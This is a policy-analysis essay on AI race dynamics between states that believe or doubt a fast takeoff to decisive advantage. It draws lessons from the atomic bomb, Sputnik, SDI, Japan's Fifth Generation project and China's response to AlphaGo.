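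A fast takeoff is the harder case for Rideout. *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog review, objects that if AI improves itself quickly enough, a resilient country might only postpone its defeat. Countermeasures help if there is time to build them after seeing what the rival's weapons can do. The review also warns that Beijing could mistake American hardening for preparation to break out ahead. A rival that believes in fast takeoff would have some reason to think so, since a state planning to seize a DSA would also want well-protected data centres. In the earlier sabotage example, the prospect of hardening even gave a half-convinced rival a reason to attack sooner. Spreading the work over many years and treating it as ordinary protection against hackers and accidents would reduce this danger, but a state that expects a fast takeoff may not think it has that much time.

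### Cooperating with a rival that may not be racing

*Against racing to AGI* starts from a different worry, that the believer may create its own competitor. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise the payoffs of a standard prisoner's dilemma to reflect the dangers of a race and the difficulty of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. In their version, each country gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0.

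Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But a country with these payoffs still never does worse by racing. It gets the same payoff either way if its rival holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. The two authors intend only the ranking of the numbers to matter, but the ranking alone produces this result.

The case for holding back therefore depends on their other claim, that a country which races makes its rival more likely to race. Suppose the rival races with probability p₀ if the first country holds back and p₁ if it doesn't. Holding back is then better when

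p₀ < ⅔ p₁

If p₀ is 0.2 and p₁ is 0.6, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing is worth 1.8. But if the rival is a doubter that would ignore the race, and both probabilities are 0.05, racing is slightly better, at 2.9 against 2.85. The argument for holding back is therefore strongest when the rival is paying attention and undecided.

Cooperation could change the result by making joint restraint worth more than 3. If joint restraint were worth 4, holding back would be worth 3.8 even with the indifferent doubter. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that countries work together on AI safety techniques, on preventing misuse, and on helping societies adapt. Two governments can do all of this without agreeing about takeoff speed. For instance, both would want to keep terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen.

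An agreement to limit AGI itself would be harder. If AGI would bring a DSA, even small violations could matter, so inspections and penalties would have to be very strong. A doubter might see no reason to let foreign inspectors into data centres that it considered commercial. NIPP (2026), an American think tank, argues that Beijing favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American law would hold the United States to a treaty while the Communist Party ignored it. This is a serious objection to a treaty without inspections, but it matters less for joint work on safety, where a cheat would have little to gain. Anyone who accepts it will also struggle to judge China's intentions, because a Chinese government might make the same offer whether it had no interest in racing or was racing in secret.

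Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in 2025 that no AGI race was under way. They pointed to fairly low government spending on frontier AI, researchers still moving between countries, and many leading models that anyone could download. This was reasonable evidence at the time, but all three conditions can change quickly.

### If the government is wrong

A government choosing among these options may be mistaken about takeoff speed, about its rival's beliefs, or about both. It could also try to remove the advantage altogether. AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, has humanity delay superintelligence until 2040, publish all AI research and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The options hold up differently under each mistake:

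| Option | Takeoff is slower than expected | Takeoff is faster than expected | The rival's beliefs are not what the government thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise not to trample | Costs little | Means little once a DSA exists | May start a doubter racing |
| Chips in escrow, self-limiting weapons | A large sacrifice for nothing | Might still bind | Likely to convince a doubter that AI is decisive |
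| War-powers law that doesn't mention AI | Still useful | Weak protection | Harmless to a doubter, little comfort to a believer |
| Promise not to sabotage | Costs little | Rules out a last resort | Ignored by a doubter, some comfort to a believer |
| Rideout | Protects against accidents and ordinary attacks | May only delay defeat | A believer may fear a breakout |
| Joint safety work | Still useful | More valuable, but may come too late | Little risk either way |
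| Delay until others catch up | Gives up years of benefits | Prevents a DSA | A doubter may see no reason to join |

Joint safety work and war-powers reform are the best options for reassuring a rival without persuading it to race, because a government could defend them without mentioning superintelligence. Resilience is nearly as good if the government builds it gradually. None of the three would do much to restrain a country that had already gained a decisive strategic advantage. The stronger commitments might, but they make sense only if the rival is already afraid.

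A government could therefore begin with the modest measures and save the stronger ones until its rival showed signs of alarm. It would need to notice the alarm in time, and Patell and Guest warn that a government may not discover until too late whether its commitments have convinced anyone. Some of the stronger measures also take a long time to prepare. Hardware that could enforce limits on what AI systems can do may take several years to develop, so engineers would have to start while the rival was still unconcerned.

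## The atomic bomb: racing a rival that was not racing, and the late Soviet mobilization

During the Second World War, physicists in several countries knew that an atomic bomb might be possible, but their governments drew different conclusions. The British and American governments thought a bomb could decide the war and feared that Germany would build one first. German officials thought nobody could finish one in time, so for most of the war the Allies were racing a country that had given up on building one. Soviet leaders had a stolen British report on the bomb by October 1941 but expanded their own small project in earnest only after the United States destroyed Hiroshima.

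### Germany decides against a bomb

In 1939, soon after chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could split, two scientists in Hamburg wrote to the German army about nuclear explosives. The army's weapons office took charge of the research when war began. In the winter of 1941–42, it had to decide whether to expand the work to an industrial scale. Scientists on the project strongly recommended the expansion in a 150-page report, while admitting that a bomb was still far off.

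The office refused, and nobody reopened the question. The historian Mark Walker, in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb* (1990), explains that until 1942 the Germans expected the war to end too soon for a bomb to matter, and that after that they could see they would not finish one in time. The Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb* places the decision at a meeting in June 1942, where the physicist Werner Heisenberg voiced his scepticism to a military delegation. Walker traces this version to Heisenberg and finds that the army had decided alone, more than six months earlier.

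Historians still dispute how hard the German scientists tried. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of "Hitler's Atomic Bomb"?*, argue that a German bomb programme "was never started" and so could not have failed. Nobody in the project worked out how a bomb would function or did any research on the fast neutrons it would need. Walker thinks the scientists did what they could with the materials they had. Both sides agree that the German state never attempted industrial-scale production, which is what mattered to its enemies.

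German officials accepted that a bomb was possible but expected it to arrive after the war. A government today might similarly accept that AGI is possible but expect it too late to affect its plans. The Germans spent heavily on weapons they hoped to use. Popp and colleagues give estimates of about 2 billion marks for the V-2 rocket and 10 million for the nuclear project. At the 1940 exchange rate, 10 million marks was about $4 million, or one five-hundredth of what the Americans spent on their bomb.

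### The Allied race

In March 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb would need kilograms of enriched uranium instead of tons. Britain's MAUD Committee concluded in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible and might take two or three years. Winston Churchill approved the project, and Franklin Roosevelt agreed that October to explore the idea. The United States formally established the Manhattan Project in August 1942, after the German army had given up on a bomb.

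Allied physicists had good reasons to fear a German bomb. Scientists in Germany had split uranium first, and Heisenberg was still there. Robert Furman, the Manhattan Project's head of foreign intelligence, later said that the project "was built on fear", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. In *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024), Walker finds it hard to imagine the United States spending so much on such a futuristic weapon without credible reports of a German project.

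Some of the evidence was reassuring. Peierls read German physics journals during the first years of the war and found no sign of a crash programme. German scientists published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays during the war, and many of them would have been too busy to do so if they had been building a bomb. A Norwegian plant supplied Germany with heavy water, a material for reactors. According to Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018), a popular account, an informant there had told the British by summer 1942 that the heavy water was going to only two addresses, which suggested small experiments. The British reportedly did not tell the Americans.

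Other evidence was alarming. Germany had ordered the Norwegian plant to raise its yearly output of heavy water from 20 litres to a ton. Walker, as summarised by the Deutsches Museum, believes that Heisenberg told the Danish physicist Niels Bohr in 1941 that bombs were feasible and that Germany was working on them. In March 1944, Robert Oppenheimer, director of the Los Alamos laboratory, wrote that a German paper made its authors look far behind, but warned that they might be feigning ignorance. No amount of German publishing could have convinced the Allies that Germany was behind, because a mistake could have meant a Nazi bomb.

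The Allies also tried to stop the German project. Norwegian commandos blew up equipment at a heavy-water plant in February 1943, American bombers attacked the plant that November, and saboteurs sank a ferry carrying much of the remaining heavy water in February 1944. The Allies believed in the weapon and sabotaged a rival that did not, as we would expect from the earlier argument about sabotage.

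The raids slowed German reactor research, but Germany had no bomb programme for them to stop. Heisenberg's last experimental reactor, in spring 1945, contained about 1.4 tons of heavy water. The first American heavy-water reactor used 6.3 tons and ran at only 300 kilowatts. Popp and colleagues calculate that a reactor over 300 times as powerful as the American one would have needed about 80 days to make enough plutonium for one bomb.

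The Germans might have inferred from the raids that their enemies took nuclear research seriously. But German intelligence apparently had no idea how large the American project was, even though about one in every 250 Americans had worked on it by August 1945. Hidden microphones recorded ten captured German scientists discussing the first news of Hiroshima. Heisenberg suggested that the report came from "some dilettante in America who knows very little about it". The scientists accepted the news only after a fuller broadcast that evening.

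### Why the Americans carried on

The Alsos mission, an American intelligence unit that followed the advancing armies, learned how little the Germans had done toward a bomb. HistoryNet reports that its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found a trove of papers in Strasbourg in November 1944, including correspondence with Heisenberg. He concluded that Germany had no atomic bomb and "was not likely to have one in a reasonable time" (quoted in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*).

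By then the Manhattan Project had already passed its peak workforce of about 125,000, and its first large plutonium reactor had started up. Popp and colleagues think that by 1944 so much money and effort had gone into the project that stopping was out of the question. The bomb could also be used in the war with Japan.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, did leave. In *Leaving the bomb project* (1985), he recalled General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, saying over dinner in March 1944 that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets, though he did not vouch for the exact words. When Rotblat learned late in 1944 that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, he asked to go home, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Holdren, in *Retrospective*, describes him as the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds.

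Some of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined out of fear of Germany, and he gave several reasons why they stayed. The most common was that they wanted to see whether their calculations were right. Some hoped that a bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

The Americans got clear information about their rival more than two years into the project, and it made no difference, whereas in the worked example of misreading, such information would have prevented the race. A government that wants to reassure a rival by proving it has no AGI project might therefore have to do so early, before the rival's own project takes on other purposes.

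### The Soviet Union hears early and acts late

By 1941, two Soviet physicists had calculated that about 10 kilograms of fissile material would be enough for a bomb, but the German invasion that June interrupted their work. Another physicist, Georgy Flyorov, then noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He rightly concluded that the United States had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet one. Peierls tells this story in his 1995 review of David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* for The New York Review of Books, though he doubts whether the letter alone would have been enough.

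Stalin's spies had better evidence. According to *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), recorded by the Atomic Heritage Foundation, the MAUD report reached Moscow in October 1941, at about the time Roosevelt heard its findings. Moscow did nothing with it, but on 28 September 1942, after further intelligence about German work, Stalin signed a decree to study whether a uranium bomb was possible.

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who took charge, was reluctant at first because he doubted that a bomb could help in the current war. When he saw the MAUD report late in 1942, he judged that it came from very good physicists and that a bomb was more feasible than his colleagues had thought. He still had few people to work with; Scientific Russia's *Nuclear research origins* reports that an August 1943 order moved the first ten to his secret Moscow laboratory. In a letter to Lavrenti Beria, the secret police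 chief, Kurchatov called Soviet uranium work "completely unsatisfactory" despite its recent growth.

Beria took over the project at the end of 1944, and it began to move faster. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for Moscow, supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. But in May 1945, Beria and Kurchatov asked for only 400 more people, including support staff. Estimates by Holloway and by Popp and colleagues show how small the project still was:

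| Programme | Date | People |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Whole war | About 1,000 |
| Soviet Union | Early 1945 | About 1,000 or fewer |
| United States | Mid-1944 | About 125,000 |
| Soviet Union | 1951 | More than 600,000 |

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that set up a Special Committee under Beria to build a bomb as fast as possible. In January 1946, he told Kurchatov to work "on a Russian scale" and not to worry about the cost. In 1951, about 200,000 of the project's workers were in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium in East Germany. The first Soviet test, on 29 August 1949, came twenty months behind Stalin's schedule. Holloway notes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that this was still several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable.

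### The reports or Hiroshima

Intelligence helped to start the Soviet project. Högselius and Klüppelberg explain in *Bomb Geographies* that Soviet officials had assumed a bomb was not possible in the foreseeable future until secret reports suggested otherwise. But those reports led only to a laboratory, and Stalin did not order a crash programme until after Hiroshima. Walker finds it difficult to imagine a comparable Soviet effort without the American one.

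One explanation for the delay is that Beria distrusted the intelligence reports. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) quotes a KGB officer who said Beria suspected they were disinformation, meant to make the Soviet Union spend huge sums on work with no future. Holloway says that Beria thought for a time that the British spies' material was too good to be true. *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, a critical review, replies that Beria himself directed the atomic espionage and first drew Stalin's attention to the Allied plans in early 1942. Beria could have done this and still doubted the reports, but the evidence of his doubts is too limited to attribute the whole delay to them.

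War and shortage explain much more of it, at least until 1944. In October 1941, the German army was advancing on Moscow, and a bomb that would take years to build could not have stopped it. According to a published summary of Holloway's chapter *Stalin and Intelligence*, Stalin kept his distance from the intelligence on the American bomb, as he had from warnings of the German invasion. The summary judges that his caution nearly led to disaster in the case of the invasion but was correct in the case of the bomb. A government can therefore have good reason to hold back even if the believer is right about the technology.

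The summer of 1945 is a better test of whether poverty delayed the Soviet bomb. Germany surrendered in May, yet the Soviet project's leaders requested only a modest expansion that month. In August the country was no richer, it had lost 26 or 27 million people, and officials did not know where they would find enough uranium. Stalin launched the crash programme anyway, which suggests that poverty alone had not held him back in the spring. The comparison is imperfect because he was still preparing to attack Japan until August, but a failure to see what the bomb would mean probably explains much of the delay in those last months.

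Stalin knew about the American bomb project before Hiroshima. Soviet agents had reported that the Americans would test a plutonium bomb in July 1945, though they expected a yield of only 5 kilotons, and the Hiroshima bomb yielded about 13.5. Holloway has found no evidence that Stalin knew of the plan to use an atomic bomb against Japan. After the attack, Stalin moved up his invasion of Japanese-held territory by two days because he feared the war would end before he could claim what the Allies had promised him. He had learned from Hiroshima how destructive the bomb was and that the United States would use it, and he could see how it might help the Americans shape the peace.

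Stalin may have begun to change his mind slightly earlier. At the Potsdam conference in July, President Truman told him that the United States had a weapon of unusual destructive force. Three Soviet officials who were there recalled Stalin saying afterwards that the Soviet project would have to speed up. Their accounts come from memoirs, however, and the decree creating the Special Committee came only after Hiroshima.

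The Soviet Union probably lost less time by starting late than the dates suggest. An earlier crash programme would have needed uranium, and most of the early supply came from Eastern Europe, which the Soviet army did not occupy until the end of the war. Spying also saved time. The best estimates are that without it, the Soviet Union would have had a bomb in 1951 or 1952. Stalin changed his mind suddenly, but unlike the late convert in the worked example, he could still catch up.

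### A monopoly without a preventive war

From 1945 to 1949, the United States had the classic motive for preventive war, because its advantage could only shrink. The military historian Gian Gentile finds that the idea of striking first became widespread in American planning, though leaders were often cryptic about it because starting a war offended American ideals. The public argument continued after the American nuclear monopoly ended. In August 1950, the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, spoke in favour of a war for peace, and the government disowned his remarks. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) summarised the case for attacking: American superiority would never be greater, and the Russians might soon have enough bombs to destroy America's industrial centres.

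No such war took place partly because the atomic monopoly gave the United States less of a military advantage than it seemed to. The country had nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. In May 1949, an American military committee concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. The war plan that followed assumed that Soviet forces would overrun much of Western Europe and that the Allies would have to fight their way back, as they had in 1944. The priority for American forces after 1945 was going home, according to American Foreign Relations' *Deterrence Strategic bombing*.

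American officials also thought they had more time than they did. Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90 per cent of the world's uranium and thorium, but the Soviet Union found as much uranium as it needed once it made the search a priority. American confidence made a preventive war seem less urgent, but the weakness of the American arsenal and the political objections to striking first better explain why there was none. The Soviet test ended that confidence in 1949, and the United States still did not attack, even though Moscow had enough plutonium for only a few bombs.

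The Soviet government knew from Fuchs how few bombs the Americans had. Stalin did not expect an attack soon, but he expected the United States to use the bomb as a threat in negotiations, so he refused to look intimidated. He told a journalist in 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves. Soviet diplomats put international control of atomic energy at the bottom of the agenda to suggest that it did not worry them, while officials inside the government called the bomb "Problem Number One". Anyone judging from Soviet diplomacy alone might have thought Stalin doubted the bomb's importance, when he was trying to build one as fast as he could. A government's public indifference to AGI would be similarly weak evidence about its private plans.

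More candour might not have prevented the race. Bohr wanted the Allies to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, hoping that both sides would treat it as a common danger. Truman's advisers on the bomb eventually recommended telling Stalin too. Holloway shared Bohr's view when he began his book but came to think that Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway. He still believes that a frank statement at Potsdam might have done less harm to relations than Truman's vague hint, although Stalin could have taken such a statement as a threat.

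### How far the comparison reaches

The atomic case is good evidence that a government can race a rival that has given up. It is also good evidence that a skeptical government can receive accurate reports for years, then change its priorities within weeks of a demonstration. Advocates of a Manhattan Project for AGI could reasonably ask what their equivalent of the Alsos mission, which investigated Germany's bomb program, would look for, and whether they would stop if it found no sign that a rival was racing.

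AI may never provide a demonstration as clear as Hiroshima. Observers can easily see whether a bomb has exploded, so even Beria, who distrusted his scientists, could check that theirs worked. After the 1949 test, he asked a physicist who had watched an American explosion in 1946 whether this one looked the same. A leader who distrusted his AI researchers would have no equally simple way to tell whether a system had begun to improve itself rapidly. He might remain unconvinced by a series of impressive results, or mistake an ordinary advance for the start of an intelligence explosion.

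Governments also controlled the bomb projects. Stalin could assign hundreds of thousands of people to the work, including prisoners, and the Americans could keep their factories secret from the public. Private companies, by contrast, build most frontier AI and sell much of it openly. Firms in a doubting country may therefore be using and copying the technology long before the country's leaders consider it decisive, which would give a late crash programme a better start than Kurchatov had. But private companies might be harder for a government to redirect than Stalin's planned economy was.

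The largest difference is that a lead in AI could grow, because AI could help design better AI. The bomb had no such effect, and even after four years of monopoly the United States could not count on winning a war with it. With the tenfold speed-up discussed earlier, a four-year delay could leave a rival 40 years of progress behind, measured at today's pace. The Soviet recovery is therefore encouraging for a doubter only if AI turns out to be more like the bomb of the 1940s than the believer expects.

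## Sputnik, missile defence, Japan's Fifth Generation and AlphaGo

Everyone could see what the atomic bomb did. Rival governments found it harder to judge how much later technological surprises had changed. The Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957. In 1982, Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason, and in 1983 the United States announced plans for a missile shield. In 2016, Google's AlphaGo program beat a champion of the board game Go.

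### Sputnik and the missile gap

In August 1957, the Soviet Union successfully tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). Several weeks later, a rocket of the same type put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit. Many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) describes how fear of this "missile gap" influenced the close presidential election of 1960 and set patterns for the rest of the arms race.

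President Eisenhower told reporters that the satellite had not made him more worried about national security. A similar scare, over a supposed Soviet lead in bombers, had faded after U-2 spy planes began flying over the country in 1956. The flights suggested that the Soviet Union had about 125 advanced bombers, not 700, according to the history site Weapons and Warfare. But Eisenhower could not share this evidence without revealing the flights, so many voters thought he was complacent.

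Eisenhower's government acted anyway. In 1958 it set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, for military research, and NASA for civilian space flight. The National Defense Education Act of the same year funded the teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. These measures were useful even though the fear behind them was exaggerated. DARPA, for instance, later funded the network that grew into the internet.

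The missile build-up is harder to defend. American intelligence estimates of Soviet ICBMs changed as follows:

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Up to 10 prototypes by mid-1959 |
| August 1958 | Capacity for 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 by 1962 |
| Before September 1961 | 140 to 200 operational |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 operational |
| October 1963 | 105 to 120 launchers operational |

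Weapons and Warfare points out that even the figure of 10 to 25 was too high. The 1963 estimate, published by the U.S. State Department, put the total deployment of the first Soviet ICBM at four launchers. The Soviets did deploy missiles in larger numbers, but years later than Americans had feared.

In its *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968), the CIA conceded that its estimates had contributed to the scare but denied that they had caused it. It blamed public comparisons of what the Soviets might build with what the Americans planned to build, and Soviet successes that had impressed everyone, including its own analysts. The CIA had an obvious interest in this explanation. British analysts had very similar raw intelligence but judged the Soviet ICBM programme more accurately because they started from different assumptions. If close allies could read similar evidence so differently, rivals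 could easily do the same with evidence about AI.

Better evidence took years to settle the question. The first successful CORONA spy satellite flew in August 1960, but Day's *Of myths and missiles* dates definitive proof that Siberia was not full of hidden missiles to late 1961. The U.S. State Department's 1961 *National Intelligence Estimate* claimed good coverage of only a little over half of the areas most likely to hold missiles. Until analysts had seen the rest, believers in the missile gap could say the missiles were there.

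Soviet officials encouraged the uncertainty whenever they could. This made their country look stronger for a while but also gave Americans a reason to build more missiles. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a number it settled on after its leaders knew there was no missile gap. The programme continued without the threat that had justified it, as the Manhattan Project had after the Alsos mission.

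### The Strategic Defense Initiative

On 23 March 1983, President Reagan announced research into ways of destroying Soviet missiles before they reached American soil. According to Physics Today, recent experiments with beam weapons had encouraged him. The programme became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), better known as Star Wars. A working shield would have come close to giving the United States a decisive strategic advantage, because the Soviet Union could no longer have retaliated against an American attack.

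According to *Strategic Computing*, a history of DARPA's computing research (Roland and Shiman, 2002), two of the officials responsible for SDI thought it would fail and take money from better projects. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, and Richard DeLauer, his superior at the Pentagon, therefore helped to move it into a separate office. That office started with $1.6 billion of research already under way. The government added $400 million to bring the total to $2 billion, a figure that seemed to suit Reagan's rhetoric. A Soviet reader of the headlines might therefore have overestimated how much had changed.

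In public, the Soviet leadership accused Washington of trying to escape retaliation so that it could strike first. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, reconstructs what happened in private from the papers of Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defence industry in the Communist Party's Central Committee. One adviser's papers will have gaps, but they are better evidence than the memories of Soviet officials, who have contradicted one another.

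Podvig found that Soviet opinion was divided. A commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. Its members could draw on experience from the Soviet Union's own missile-defence laser programme, which had ended in 1978 after disappointing results. The defence industry, however, saw Reagan's plan as a chance to get money for its own projects.

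The industry won at first, and in July 1985 the Soviet leadership approved two large packages of research into missile defence and space weapons. The aim was to have the technology available by 1995 in case the country needed it, with no commitment to deploy anything. Many of the projects had begun in the 1970s, and only their justification was new. So the Soviet Union started to match SDI even though its experts had advised that the American weapons were far off.

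The effort faded within about two years. Its showpiece was Skif-DM, a test version of a spacecraft meant to eventually carry a laser. Early in 1987, officials cancelled the onboard experiments that looked most like weapons tests, apparently to protect arms talks with the United States. A software error kept the spacecraft from reaching orbit that May, and work on its successor had stopped by September.

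The Soviet Union turned instead to cheaper ways of getting past a missile shield. Two days after the Reykjavik summit of October 1986, the Politburo asked for faster work on countermeasures. Engineers proposed engines with a shorter burn, to give American weapons less time to hit the missile. They also planned to spin missiles so that a laser could not heat one spot for long, and to add decoys and manoeuvrable warheads. One design gave a missile eight separate second stages, so that the defence would have faced many targets soon after launch. Other projects aimed to shoot down the satellites that the shield would depend on.

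Most of these plans stayed on paper, ready for use if the United States went ahead with SDI. According to Podvig, they still gave Soviet leaders the confidence to pursue cuts in nuclear weapons without first getting the limits on SDI they had insisted on at Reykjavik.

Unlike racing and sabotage, countermeasures reduce what a doubter stands to lose if the believer is right. In the earlier sabotage example, a doubter that stood to lose 100 would attack once it thought the believer more than 20 per cent likely to be right. If countermeasures cut the possible loss to 20, even a doubter certain that the believer was right would only break even by attacking. SDI was vulnerable to countermeasures because a missile shield has to stop nearly every warhead. It is much less clear whether a rival could counter a superintelligence so cheaply.

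The doubters were right about the shield, which the United States never built. Some Americans still credit SDI with winning the Cold War by drawing the Soviet Union into a race it could not afford. Podvig found no evidence of this. Few of the Soviet projects were new, most never got beyond research, and the most expensive ones had started before SDI. He thinks SDI made arms control harder and strengthened the Soviet officials who wanted confrontation. One of the anti-SDI projects also produced a gliding warhead, which engineers flew twice in 1990. Russia tested it again in 2004 in response to a later American missile defence plan.

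SDI is the clearest of these cases in which a doubter neither built a rival system nor attacked the believer's. But the Soviet Union took about four years to reach that position, and for part of that time it funded a programme that its own experts had given it little reason to start.

### Japan's Fifth Generation

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began its Fifth Generation project in 1982. Within ten years, the ministry hoped to have computers that could listen, speak and draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge. According to *Heading toward Artificial Intelligence 2.0* (Pan, 2016), the planned machine would have had 1,000 processing units working in parallel.

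Japan's Fifth Generation plan alarmed the US Congress more than it alarmed American computer scientists. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan was about to take over a technology invented in the United States. Feigenbaum repeated the warning to a House committee. When DARPA asked for $50 million to start its own AI programme, a senior congressional aide, Anthony Battista, told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, that he should be spending substantially more.

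Cooper and Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's main computing office, had visited Japan and come back convinced that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path. Kahn wanted the money because he thought American research in chips, computer design and AI was ready for rapid progress. Citing Japan as a threat was a good way to get the money. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted to Roland and Shiman. DeLauer seems to have been more sincerely worried.

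DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan that Congress funded, promised a new generation of "machine intelligence technology". It proposed a robot vehicle that could scout across country, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders plan battles. Roland and Shiman put the total cost at just over $1 billion between 1983 and 1993.

The programme did not produce machine intelligence. DARPA cancelled the robot vehicle and the pilot's assistant, but the naval planning system worked. Computer vision and expert systems (programs that apply rules taken from human specialists) were the biggest disappointments, while speech recognition and language processing met or exceeded their targets. A logistics program helped move American forces in the 1991 Gulf War, and some admirers say it repaid everything DARPA had spent on AI. The programme also helped show that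 computers with very many processors could work, though they remained hard to program.

Britain responded with the Alvey programme, launched in 1983 with a budget of about £350 million over five years, including £200 million from the government. It brought universities and companies together but did not make the British computer industry competitive. In 1990 Fujitsu, one of the Japanese companies that had taken part in the Fifth Generation project, bought 80 per cent of ICL, Britain's largest computer maker.

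By then the Japanese project was failing too. A news report reproduced by San José State University put its cost at $400 million and said the government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Pan puts the cost at $850 million and says the project made no breakthroughs on the main technical problems. He concludes that progress in AI should come mainly from new ideas and software, with hardware in a supporting role.

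America's lead over Japan in AI and software grew during those ten years. Roland and Shiman credit this partly to Strategic Computing and partly to other government programmes and private companies. But some of the programme's supporters thought Japan's project had gone wrong before the United States responded. If they were right, the United States was competing with a project that would have failed anyway. The officials who asked for the money had said as much in private.

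What officials tell legislators can be a poor guide to what their government believes. DARPA's leaders sounded convinced of a Japanese threat because Congress was willing to fund a response to one. A Japanese analyst who read the hearings would have badly overestimated how seriously DARPA's leaders took that threat.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, built AlphaGo, which beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's best player. On 20 July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017) calls the plan "seminal".

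Many writers have called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment". The claim goes back to a New York Times interview with two unnamed professors who had advised the government on AI. According to Quartz, they said the defeats had contributed to the plan's ambitions. Axios (2017), citing the same newspaper, wrote that the "Go debacle" had led China to a Sputnik moment, and by 2019 Newsweek was using the phrase as settled fact. The investor Kai-Fu Lee did much to popularise the comparison, but in a passage quoted by de Seta he wrote that the excitement "didn't quite rival America's reaction to Sputnik".

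AlphaGo made an impression in China. The authorities banned live coverage of its match against Ke Jie, probably to spare national pride. Investors hurried into AI, and China accounted for 48 per cent of the world's AI venture funding in 2017, according to Lee's account, published by the Asia Society.

But China had started planning earlier. Ding (2018), in *Deciphering China’s AI Dream*, calls it a myth that the 2017 plan was the beginning. Most of the dates below come from that study:

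| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2015 | "Internet Plus" initiative, later closely tied to AI |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol |
| April 2016 | Five-year plan for robotics, with a focus on AI |
| July 2016 | List of 15 national science "megaprojects", without AI |
| February 2017 | AI becomes the sixteenth megaproject |
| May 2017 | AlphaGo beats Ke Jie |
| June 2017 | The city of Tianjin announces a $5 billion AI fund |
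| July 2017 | National AI plan |

The match against Ke Jie cannot have been the main cause of the plan, because it took place less than two months before publication and AI had been a megaproject since February. The match against Lee Sedol is harder to rule out, because most of the AI policies that Ding lists came after it. But the robotics plan followed only a month later, so officials must have done much of the work on it before the match. AI was also still missing from the list of megaprojects four months after the match, which is odd if the match had shocked the government as much as Sputnik shocked Americans.

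Other evidence suggests that AlphaGo sped up something already under way. Lawfare noted that China had overtaken the United States in the number of AI research papers published and cited. *Towards a new generation of artificial intelligence in China*, by Wu, Lu and colleagues, dates the national plan from 2015 to 2030, which would put its start before either match. Pan is a co-author, so this is an insider's account and could make the planning look tidier than it was. Ding rejects the idea that everything began in 2017 but still counts the 2016 match as a turning point. AlphaGo probably raised the priority of AI in Beijing and helped AI's supporters get money.

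AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol did not make China's planners believe in a fast takeoff. Pan's article, published nine months later, mentions AlphaGo alongside other advances such as driverless vehicles and IBM's medical software. Pan thought machines might surpass people in specialised fields but were unlikely to do so in general intelligence within 60 years. In November 2017 he became head of the committee that advised the government on carrying out the plan, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The plan's targets were largely industrial, including a core AI industry with an output of 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 1 trillion yuan, about $150 billion, by 2030.

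A striking demonstration can therefore persuade a government that doubts a fast takeoff to spend heavily on AI without changing its view of takeoff. An American who saw only the spending might have thought China had joined a race to AGI, but the government's chief adviser on the plan expected AGI to take most of the century. His forecast already looks much too slow, but it was a reasonable guide to China's aims in 2017.

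### Why famous cases are a biased sample

| Case | What the rival believed | What it did | How the beliefs turned out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sputnik, 1957 | The American public feared a missile gap; Eisenhower did not | Created new agencies and built up its missiles | Eisenhower was right |
| Strategic Defense Initiative, 1983 | Soviet leaders were worried; their experts thought the weapons were far off | Began a matching programme, let it fade and planned countermeasures | The experts were right |
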